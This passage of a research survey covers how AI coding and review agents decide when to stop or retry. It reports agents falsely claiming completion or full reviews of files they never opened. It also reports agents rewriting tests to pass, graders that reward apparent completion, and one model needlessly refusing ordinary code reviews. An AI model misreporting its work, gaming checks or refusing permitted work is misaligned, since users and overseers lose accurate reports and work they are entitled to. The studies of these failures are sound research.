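| Neither probabilities nor reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
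| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The model couldn't be expected to match a policy that uses probabilities it didn't know, so the 23% is weak evidence about its reasoning. The comparison between 20% and 94% is fairer, because the model had the same information in both cases. In one game with probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28 and γ at 0.2, the model without reasoning checked the least likely box first, then the most likely, and committed to the third. That strategy earns 0.046 on average, while committing to the most likely box at the start earns 0.68.

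In real tasks the agent has to estimate the probabilities. The method the paper is named after puts a corrected estimate into the prompt and leaves the decision to the model. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, Qwen3-8B could answer directly or first search for a document, which again reduced the reward. It answered 23% of questions correctly when it never searched and 58% when it always did. The search penalty was so large that both strategies earned about the same, so to do better the agent had to decide for each question whether to search.

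Using past outcomes to correct the model's stated confidence lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029. When the prompt included the corrected figure, the model adjusted how much it searched to the cost much more closely, but average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

In a coding task, the agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the file's name. It could test one feature of the format or run its code straight away, and each action carried a penalty. Even after training on 1,400 such tasks, an agent without estimates always began with a test, including when running the code carried the smaller penalty. An agent trained with estimates from a small separate model varied its approach with the penalties. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent without estimates, and the improvement was statistically significant only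 where the penalty for running the code was no larger than the penalty for a test.

These experiments show that a small model can weigh costs against probabilities if it receives both. They are much simpler than real agent work, and the most common error in them was checking too much.

### Why a fixed confidence threshold falls short

A simpler stopping rule is to submit once confidence reaches a fixed level, such as 0.8, regardless of how much the next step would help.

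Suppose two patches each work with probability 0.60, and a patch's value is its probability of working minus 0.05 for each additional step the agent takes. One more step would raise the first patch's probability to 0.90, but further steps would not improve the second. With a threshold of 0.6 or lower, the agent submits both immediately, for an average value of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.8, the first patch is worth 0.85, but the agent keeps working on the second until it reaches its limit. If that takes ten steps, the second patch is worth 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 and the average is 0.475. The best policy is to take one step on the first patch and submit the second immediately, for an average of 0.725. No fixed threshold can do this, because both patches start with the same confidence.

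*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri et al., 2026) proves that for any factor K, there is a stopping problem in which the best policy earns more than K times as much as the best fixed threshold, even if the probability of being correct is known exactly. This can happen when every attempt starts with almost no chance of being right. A low threshold stops promising attempts while they are worth almost nothing, while a high one lets them continue but also keeps hopeless attempts running until the limit. Perfect calibration doesn't solve this problem, because a fixed threshold doesn't take into account how an attempt is likely to develop.

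The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that thresholds do badly on ordinary tasks. Ehab and colleagues also studied reasoning models that solve mathematics problems without tools. They cut off recorded reasoning after each paragraph, made the model answer, and trained a small stopping policy on the results. The user sets how much further reasoning must raise the chance of a correct answer to be worth continuing. At a setting of 0.00001 per token, another 1,000 tokens must raise that chance by at least one percentage point. The policy shortened the models' output by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy, so the models had often kept reasoning after they could already answer.

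### How overconfidence leads to an early stop

Overconfidence makes the next step look less useful than it is. Let r be the share of failing results that the step would turn into successes, and assume that it never breaks a correct result. The step then raises the probability of success by (1 − p) × r. Since r can't exceed 1, the gain is never more than 1 − p. If the agent will submit after this step, the step is worth taking when

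(1 − p) × r > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c / r

In the login example, testing repairs a quarter of the failures, raising the probability from 0.60 to 0.70. So r is 0.25 and the cutoff is 1 − 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.80. The true probability, 0.60, is below the cutoff, so the agent should run the test. But an agent that estimates the probability at 0.95 expects a gain of only 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, which is less than the cost of 0.05. By this estimate, even a test that repaired every failure would only break even. The agent therefore stops and misses a net gain of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

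Overconfidence changes the decision only if it pushes the estimate past the cutoff. In the software repairs described earlier, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated on average a 73% chance that a finished patch worked, although only 35% did. An agent with that estimate would still take the step above, because 0.73 is below the cutoff of 0.80. If the step cost 0.10, the cutoff would be 0.60 and the agent would stop, even though the true expected gain, 0.65 × 0.25 or about 0.16, is greater than the cost.

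An agent can also overestimate r, the chance that its next attempt will repair the fault. It then makes too many attempts instead of too few.

### Stopping with time left

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 software projects. Each project was a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as writing an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updating it for each later version. The agent had two to four hours for each request and started from the code it had left after the previous one. Tests that were mostly hidden from the agent graded each request as passed or failed.

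Across all models, 65% of requests failed, but only 12% of the failed requests lasted until the final five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed request used between 24% and 37% of its allotted time, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. Only Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro often ran out of time.

To find out why the agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 final reports. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them without access to the outcome or the name of the model that wrote each report, and a second labelling of 209 cases agreed in 94.5% of comparisons. In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported completion and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a failing check or missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agent gave the time limit as its reason in only 3%, and the remaining 19% ended without a final report.

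Agents reported completion without naming a shortcoming in 73% of passed requests and 52% of failed ones, so such a report is 0.73 / 0.52 = 1.40 times as likely after a success as after a failure. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand, the report would raise the odds of success from 1 to 1.40, and the probability from 50% to 1.40 / 2.40, or about 58%. At the actual success rate of 35%, it raises the probability only to 43%.

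The value of a report depends heavily on the model. The last column repeats this calculation for each model, starting from even odds and using that model's published failure rates.

| Model | Requests failed | Failed despite a report of completion | Chance of success after such a report, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 63% |
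| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | 57% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% | 58% |

The two Claude models' reports are more useful because they mention gaps in 68% and 52% of the models' failed requests, compared with at most 37% for the other models. Like the other models, though, the Claude models stopped with time left.

An agent that stops with time left may not have stopped too early, since more work might not have helped. When a model passed a request in some sessions and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. The grading was also strict. In tasks about making code faster, 88.2% of failed requests had correct output but didn't beat the speed of a reference solution. An agent that reported such a request as complete may have delivered working code that ran faster than the original.

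Still, an early mistake does more harm when later work builds on it. Agents passed 70.2% of requests when they had passed the previous one, and 14.1% when they had failed it. Part of this difference arises because some projects are harder throughout.

### Reviews with unread files

Document reviews make it easier to tell whether an agent skipped work it could have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

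A program counted a file as read if the output of the agent's tools contained at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of read and unread files.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of these: claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
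|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if the agent claims a full review or doesn't mention that its review was incomplete. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs had a misleading report. The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so brevity doesn't excuse the omission.

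The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether the unread parts mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, at 77%, but their users at least knew that it was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited handing parts of the work to subagents (additional agents that the main one starts). Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but it didn't make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest. When a review was still incomplete, its report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

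The rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers used larger sets of files, with defects spread over several files, because smaller and simpler sets hadn't reliably produced the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### False claims in everyday work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between developers and agents in real projects. One researcher labeled 435 randomly sampled work reports by comparing them with the preceding conversation and tool results, and another verified the labels. At least one false or unsupported claim appeared in 37% of the reports. A claim counted as false or unsupported only if there was evidence against it or it went beyond the records, so the absence of a test wasn't enough.

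To classify what agents get wrong, two of the researchers independently coded a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. The coders' agreement averaged 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observation | 13% | The agent counted 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
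| Misattributed evidence | 8% | It reported a new fix as running and healthy, but the health check belonged to an older version |
| Overstated success | 69% | It reported "Done" after sending the changes to the wrong repository |
| Faulty explanation | 12% | It presented an untested cause of missing sound as established |

A claim can belong to more than one category. The shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so they probably underrepresent errors that are hard to spot.

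Agents that overstated their success had usually done real work. In the wrong-repository case, 225 tests had passed. In another case, a plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds with a simulated client, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In 110 of the claims in this category, the agent overstated how complete the work was. In 71, it promised behaviour that was missing under some condition, and in 56, it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

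Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. An agent should take this burden on the user into account when it decides whether one more check is worthwhile.

### Mistaken beliefs and weak checks

Agents are generally overconfident, so a mistaken estimate of success may cause them to stop early. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies asked agents for a probability when they stopped. The closest to a direct test is Ding and colleagues' file-reading task, where replacing the agent's estimates with confidently wrong ones lowered its average reward to 0.203, compared with 0.259 for the trained agent that received no estimates. A mistaken belief also can't explain the 26% of failed requests in which the agent named a problem and stopped anyway.

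An agent can become overconfident in its work by relying on a weak test. Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of being correct, and it passes a test that every correct patch would pass. If a broken patch has a 10% chance of passing, the probability that the patch is correct rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.1), or about 94%. If the agent misread the task and based both the patch and the test on that misreading, a broken patch might pass 90% of the time, and the probability rises only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.9), or about 63%. An agent that mistakes the second kind of test for the first overestimates the chance that its patch is correct by 31 percentage points, and may stop too early as a result.

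Zeng and colleagues found cases that fit this description. One agent built software that arranges the parts of a web page. It passed all the public tests even though the agent had implemented a feature called floats incorrectly. Only two of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. On another project, involving encrypted connections, a successful agent set up an independent test suite from the available materials and fixed the faults it exposed, while an unsuccessful agent tested only against one existing program.

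Some agents had already seen evidence of the fault. In one session, the documentation specified a value of 0, but the agent's code returned an error value. The agent accepted this because the previous version's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Another agent reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written itself, although the official specification was in its workspace. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how many failures had each cause.

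The records often contain enough information to expose a false claim. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the work before it. It found 87% of the claims that the researchers had labelled as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. An agent might therefore benefit from reading its own history more systematically before reporting, but the study didn't test whether this would make agents continue working.

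### Training that rewards apparent completion

An agent may also stop early because its training rewarded reports that sound finished. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for completed work, 0.5 for an honest account of partial work and 0 for a false claim of completion that it detects. If it detects only 20% of false claims, a false claim scores 0.8 on average, more than an honest account of partial work. Finishing the work scores the full point but takes longer. Honesty about partial work scores higher on average than a false claim only if the grader detects more than half of false claims.

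Smyth and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it. They support it by citing OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The remedy may still have had some effect, but there is no version of those models without it for comparison.

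Training could have the same result without rewarding any false claim. If every training task was easy enough to finish, the model would never have claimed completion without achieving it, so it might have learned either to complete tasks or only to claim that it had. Smyth and colleagues also cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short interactions stopped early even when they could have continued. Training on short interactions would explain early stopping, but not why the agent claims to have read files that it never opened.

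### Misunderstood requirements

An agent can check its work carefully and still stop too early if it has misunderstood the task. If the developer wants the login page to reject accounts without an email address, and the agent makes it accept them, the agent may be right that its code does what it intended, but its confidence doesn't cover whether the code does what the developer wants. Further tests based on the same interpretation won't reveal the mistake, but asking the developer might.

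*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common this is. Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 27% of them and misreported its own work in 23%. In 44% of the misreadings, the instructions had left out something important. For example, one developer asked for pagination and meant numbered pages, but the agent built a page that loads more content as the user scrolls.

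GPT-5.4 assigned these labels. Its judgments of the cause matched human experts' judgments in only 72% of the cases Tang and colleagues checked, so the 44% is approximate. The analysis also misses mistakes that developers corrected themselves without complaining to the agent.

When a request is unclear, the agent also has to decide how many questions to ask before acting. In *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, Liu and Gottron describe a method that uses simulated medical conversations to train models to recognise when they have enough information. They say that models without this training stop both too early and too late, but give no figures.

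### Wrong beliefs, misleading reports and justified refusals

An agent's report can be false because the agent was wrong about its work or because it misdescribed what it had done. The agent that built the faulty web-page software had seen no failing test, so its report of completion may have been an honest mistake. When an agent claims to have read every file but the record of its actions shows otherwise, Smyth and colleagues call this overclaiming, whether or not the agent intended to mislead, because their definition compares the report only with that record. The record doesn't establish what the agent "believed" when it wrote the report, since a model can overlook text in its own context.

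Separating these cases requires recording the agent's judgment, its actions and the true outcome independently. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) does part of this for agents that control a simulated robot. The agent calls a function named "done" when it considers the task complete, and a hidden program checks the result without telling the agent. Some attempts failed even though the robot had carried out its commanded movements, so a record of successful actions didn't establish that the task was done.

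Stopping before a task is complete can also be the right decision. In the earlier example of a note with two Bitcoin addresses, suppose each address is equally likely to be correct, and paying the wrong one does three times as much harm as paying the correct one does good. Sending the money has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, while not sending it has a value of 0, so the agent should ask the user instead. Likewise, an agent should give up on a bug it has no realistic chance of fixing, provided it reports the bug as unfixed.

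Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews in Smyth and colleagues' study because of its security safeguards. Reviewing a user's own code for faults is ordinary defensive work, so these refusals were probably unnecessary, but they didn't mislead anyone into thinking a review had taken place. The agents in Zeng and colleagues' study that named a failing check and stopped were also open about the problem. Whether they stopped too early depends on whether they could have fixed it in the remaining time, typically about an hour, and no one tested this by letting them continue.

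## Why agents retry without end

An agent can keep trying after further attempts are no longer worthwhile. Sometimes the program that runs the agent has no effective limit on retries. In other cases, the agent fails repeatedly without lowering its estimate of its chance of success. Some agents also keep repairing a result that was already correct until they break it.

### Loops that no limit covers

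*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as one that repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective condition for ending. The paper's tool, IAL-Scan, looks for such loops with static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. It traces every path by which the output of one model call can lead to another, then checks whether some limit covers the whole path.

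The researchers applied the tool to 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, all written in Python with one of eight common frameworks. The static analysis produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 filtered to 74. The researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six loops had a limit, but in a place the tool hadn't recognised.

One of the confirmed loops is in Bisheng, in a function that connects an agent to models from the company Moonshot. The function works as follows:

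1. It sends the conversation so far to the model.
2. It reads a status field in the response, which shows whether the model wants to use a tool.
3. If the model has asked for a web search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. As long as the status field shows a tool request, it returns to the first step with the longer conversation.

The model's output therefore determines whether the loop continues. The function doesn't count rounds or measure time. Its "break" command exits only the inner loop over the tool requests in a single response.

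Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. If the model had a 50% chance of finishing after each response, about one run in a million would need more than 20 responses. But if some input leads the model to request another search every time, the calls continue until the money runs out or the conversation exceeds the model's context window. Hou and colleagues point out that an outside user could craft a request or document to cause this.

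A program can also have a limit that doesn't cover the whole loop. Suppose the login agent may take 20 turns per attempt, and an evaluator makes it try again whenever the tests fail. The count restarts with each attempt, so 50 rejected attempts can use 1,000 turns. To end this loop, the developer would have to limit the number of rejections or the total cost of the run.

The most common pattern, found in 17 of the 68 loops, was unlimited retrying after an error. In a project called LiteRAG, the program asks a model for a plan. If it can't read the plan, it ignores the error and asks again. An example virtual assistant from NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by telling the model to give a real output, also with no limit on retries.

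The 47 projects make up 0.7% of those examined. This figure covers only detected structural faults, so it doesn't measure how common endless loops are or how often the detected ones ran out of control in use. The tool also misses some faults. The researchers found seven more loops when they checked the alerts that two other methods had raised in 264 of the projects. Static analysis also can't detect an agent that has a working limit but makes no progress before reaching it.

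### How failures should change the estimate

Suppose the login agent doesn't know how likely another try is to fix the bug. It treats every success rate θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and assumes that all tries share the same rate. The probability of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ over all values of θ, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n failures followed by a success is

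1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

Dividing this by the probability of n failures gives the chance that the next try succeeds:

P(success | n failures) = 1/(n + 2)

The estimated chance of success starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.33 after one failure and 0.2 after three. If success is worth ten times the effort of a try, another try is worthwhile while the estimate is above 0.1. After eight failures the estimate is 0.1, so the next try breaks even. After nine it is about 0.09, and the agent should stop. Planning several tries ahead doesn't change this, because each further failure would lower the estimate again.

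An agent that never lowers its estimate from 0.5 always expects to gain 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from the next try, so it never stops retrying, however often it fails.

A constant estimate of the chance of success can be correct when failures are independent. In the earlier example of the unreliable remote service, nine failures in a row are bad luck, and the tenth try still has a 50% chance. But if the agent is editing the wrong function, all its tries fail for the same reason, and it should lower its estimate after each failure.

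How long an agent retries also depends on how certain it is at the start. Suppose it begins with the belief that the success rate is near one half, held as firmly as if it had already seen four successes and four failures. Its estimate after n failures is then 5/(n + 10), and it should stop after 41 failures instead of nine. An agent can follow the rules of probability exactly and still retry far too long because it was too sure at the start.

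### A record of failure can encourage repetition

Agents normally keep each failed tool call and its error message in their history, on the assumption that the model will then avoid repeating the call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars, the paper compared how likely each model was to write a faulty call before and after the history recorded that the call had failed.

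The record made all six models more likely to write the faulty call again. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always wrote their most probable next token, they produced the exact faulty call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate after the failure ranged from 43% for the smallest model to 0% for two others.

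To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The neutral message produced 83% of the original effect. The models were therefore mostly copying text already in their context, and a clearer error message made little difference.

The remedies that worked changed or blocked the text of the failed call. Replacing the call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect, and a filter that stops the model from writing the same string again makes exact repetition impossible. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks the most probable token produces the same output when given the same context.

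Gumaan wrote the faulty calls in advance, and the models would hardly ever have chosen them. In a real loop, the agent has chosen the failing call itself, so the call's probability is already high and has less room to rise. The effect was also weaker in the larger model of each family, and the study doesn't show whether it occurs in models above 1.7 billion parameters.

### Which models get stuck

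*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing how agents improve or stall during a run, measures repetition in larger models. It counts a loop when an agent returns to an earlier state and immediately repeats the same actions. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that are part of such repeats. One of the test environments, FrozenLake, is a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole.

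| Model | Loop ratio, FrozenLake | Loop ratio, WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Larger models usually looped less, though Qwen3-30B looped slightly more than Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake. The most capable models hardly looped at all in these environments.

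Fairly large models can still get stuck in loops on harder tasks. The *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), which tests planning over a network of real-world knowledge, reports that Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each looped in 73% of medium-difficulty tasks. Kimi K2 recovered from 29% of its loops and Llama from 17%. On the hardest tasks, Kimi K2 visited its most-visited state about six times per run on average.

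*TIDE* attributes loops to overconfidence because the models' token probabilities were concentrated on very few actions during loops. This kind of confidence is different from a high stated chance of success, since a model can be almost certain to write a particular action next without giving any estimate of whether it will work.

The environment can also contribute to repeated retries by giving the agent no new evidence after a failed action. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model tries to open a mechanical lockbox by moving its joints. A failed move leaves the box unchanged, so the model receives the same observation again. Trials with more looping had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.69), but some trials may have been harder, which could have caused both.

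### Repairs that damage correct work

Agents sometimes keep working after they have finished a task. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, call this a termination miss and distinguish it from a step loop, in which the agent repeats earlier steps without justification. They produced their test cases by inserting such failures into successful runs, so the study can't show how common either failure is. Working past the end of a task may only waste money, but it can also damage the finished work.

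Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this danger in loops where a verifier checks a result and a repairer revises it. Their method, VRR-Stop, uses four probabilities:

- the false acceptance rate ρ₀, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong result
- the false rejection rate ρ₁, the chance that it rejects a correct one
- the repair rate α, the chance that a repair turns a wrong result into a correct one
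- the damage rate β, the chance that a repair turns a correct result into a wrong one

Let b be the probability that the current result is correct. After another repair it is b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α, so the gain is

G = (1 − b)α − bβ

The gain is zero at b* = α/(α + β). On average, another repair helps when b is below this boundary and does harm when b is above it. VRR-Stop estimates b from the verifier's votes and stops once the estimate reaches b*.

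With a repair rate of 0.3 and a damage rate of 0.2, the boundary is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If 80% of results are correct at the start and the agent tries to repair all of them, the gain is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.10, and the share of correct results falls to 0.70. The next two rounds lower it to 0.65 and 0.625, and each further round halves the remaining distance to 0.60. If only 40% of results had been correct at the start, the same process would have raised the share towards 0.60, first to 0.50 and then to 0.55.

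A good verifier avoids much of the damage by showing which results need repair. Suppose it wrongly accepts 30% of wrong results and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If it rejects a result with b = 0.80, b falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.14), or about 0.36, and repair is worthwhile. If those error rates are instead 50% and 40%, a rejection lowers b only to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.10), or about 0.76. That is still above the boundary, so the agent should keep the rejected result.

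### When acceptance rises while validity falls

If Q is the share of results that are correct, the verifier accepts a share of

A = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)Q

The factor in brackets, Youden's J, is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct results minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If J is positive and the error rates stay the same, acceptance can rise only when validity rises, apart from chance variation in small samples.

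The acceptance rate and the share of correct results can move in opposite directions when the verifier's error rates change. Suppose 80% of results are correct at first, with a false acceptance rate of 0.2 and a false rejection rate of 0.1. The verifier accepts 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 76% of them. After a round of repair, only 70% are correct, but the wrong ones look more convincing and the false acceptance rate has risen to 0.6. The verifier now accepts 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 81%. A developer who saw only the acceptance rate would think the repairs were working.

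Wu and colleagues describe one such case from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The correct original answer, $75, received only four of the verifier's eight votes. The repairer changed it to $40, which was wrong but received six.

### A stress test with a misled repairer

In that case the researchers had given the repairer a false version of the problem, with "every 10 minutes" changed to "every 17 minutes". They altered the repairer's version this way throughout their stress test, while the verifier saw the original. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct. VRR-Guard, a more cautious alternative to VRR-Stop, replaces the current answer only if the new one receives at least five more of the eight votes.

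| | Qwen2.5-3B, original problem | Qwen2.5-3B, altered problem | Llama-3-8B, altered problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74.0% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Five rounds of repair | 87.5% | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| VRR-Stop | 84.5% | 72.2% | 22.3% |
| VRR-Guard | 81.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Verifier's J | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Boundary b* | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The paper emphasises VRR-Stop's 60.6-point advantage over five rounds of repair in the stress test with Qwen. But that baseline repairs every answer five times, including those the verifier has accepted, with a repairer that is working on the wrong problem. Making no repairs gave 70.0%, and VRR-Stop's 2.2-point advantage over this could be due to chance. A simple rule that stopped once most of the votes were favourable gave 69.0%, which VRR-Stop beat by a statistically significant 3.2 points.

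When the repairer had the original problem, five rounds of repair worked best. VRR-Stop scored three points lower because it stopped too soon, and VRR-Guard scored 6.5 points lower. The boundary ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across the three settings, so no single confidence threshold would have suited all three.

VRR-Stop failed with Llama because the verifier accepted correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. VRR-Stop estimates error rates mainly from patterns in the verifier's votes, which here contained almost no information. VRR-Stop estimated a false rejection rate of 0.08 when the true rate was 0.61, so it treated rejections of correct answers as strong evidence that they were wrong. More data made the estimate worse. With the true rates, the same stopping rule kept all the original answers, and accuracy stayed at 80.3%.

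### Limits on steps and cost

A limit on steps or money ends a loop whatever its cause, as long as it covers the whole run, but choosing the limit is difficult. In the retry example with a uniform prior, the chance of success within k tries is k/(k + 1). The agent always makes the first try, makes the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/3, so the average number of tries is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Each try costs 0.1 of the prize.

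| Maximum number of tries | Chance of success | Average number of tries | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.8 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 97% | 4.0 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 99% | 5.2 | 0.47 |

Limits of three and 30 tries do worse than a limit of nine by about the same amount, because three stops the agent too early and 30 too late. Without a limit, the agent would almost certainly succeed eventually, but the average number of tries would be infinite because a few nearly hopeless tasks would take up almost all of them.

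*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) suggests how much a strict limit on retries can lower an agent's success rate. A Llama 3.1 agent had to choose a suitable tool among misleading alternatives. The upper bound on its success rate was 0.50 without a retry, 0.57 with one, and 0.63 if that retry excluded the tool already tried. It was 0.70 after two retries with simulated error messages as feedback. The messages therefore did no harm here, unlike in Gumaan's much smaller models, although the extra retry may explain some of the gain.

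Retries don't help if the first error is irreversible. A limit of three attempts still allows an agent to send three emails to the wrong person. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to designing agent loops, therefore recommends both a budget and human approval for irreversible actions. It also advises developers never to count a run that ended in an error as a success.

### Detecting a lack of progress

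A program can stop a repeating agent before the agent uses up its budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines repetition as the same tool call with identical arguments in at least three consecutive turns. Such repetition occurred in 12.4% of one model's test runs and 28.9% of another's.

Such a rule takes little compute, but an agent can easily evade it by accident, for example by alternating between two failing actions or rewording the same search each time. The rule can also stop an agent that reasonably checks three times whether a long build has finished.

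A language model can recognise less obvious repetition. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 scores each turn for repetition from 0 to 1, where 0.6 means a similar strategy with superficial changes and 1 means an exact copy of a failed action. This takes extra model calls. In Bi and colleagues' system, the slowest check was the search for step loops, which took about 85 seconds because it compares many pairs of passages from the run.

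Stopping at the first loop also ends runs that would have recovered. In the *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those. A detector that stopped it immediately would have unnecessarily ended about 8% of all its easy runs (0.13 × 0.62). A warning or a forced change of approach would preserve more of these runs.

However, less repetition doesn't guarantee more success. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) describes a method for choosing actions that produced the least repetition in all 16 settings tested but didn't always improve task performance. An agent can stop repeating one wrong action and try many different wrong ones instead.

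### Checks from outside the loop

An agent that judges its own progress may continue because it counts activity as success. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a web service that ran an autonomous loop for 61 cycles over about six weeks. The loop accepted its own work in all 57 cycles it evaluated, because each had produced a new analysis. Meanwhile, sign-ups, payments and other outside measures were zero or flat. After the operators switched to an external check of real-world results, the agent began to ship changes instead of writing analyses. This is a single case without a comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

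An external check can also end a loop too early by accepting a wrong result, and this risk grows with the number of attempts. Suppose each new patch has a 5% chance of working, and the tests accept every working patch but also 10% of broken ones. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of producing a working patch that passes and a 9.5% chance (0.95 × 0.1) of producing a broken one that passes. An agent that keeps retrying will almost always get a patch accepted, but the first accepted patch has only about a 34% chance (0.05/0.145) of working.

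A faulty test can keep an agent retrying. If a mistake in the test makes every correct patch fail, an agent that must pass the test will continue until it reaches another limit or changes the test.

### Handing over after several failures

An agent that can hand a task to someone else should usually stop trying sooner than one that can't. Suppose that escalating the login bug is worth 0.55 of the prize on average, after subtracting the value of the developer's time. Another try uses up 0.1 of the prize and, if it works, gains 0.45 by making escalation unnecessary. If it works with probability p, it is worthwhile only when 0.45p > 0.1, or p > 0.22. With the estimate p = 1/(n + 2) after n failures, the agent should escalate after three failures, whereas without that option it would give up after nine.

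Asking for help after the first failure would be too early, because the next try still has a one-in-three chance of success. If the developer were busy and the value of help were only 0.2, the threshold would drop to 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the agent should make seven tries before asking. A fixed rule such as "ask after three failures" is right only for a particular value of help, and it has no effect when an agent has already broken correct work and had the result accepted.

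## What counterfactual replay shows about a single decision

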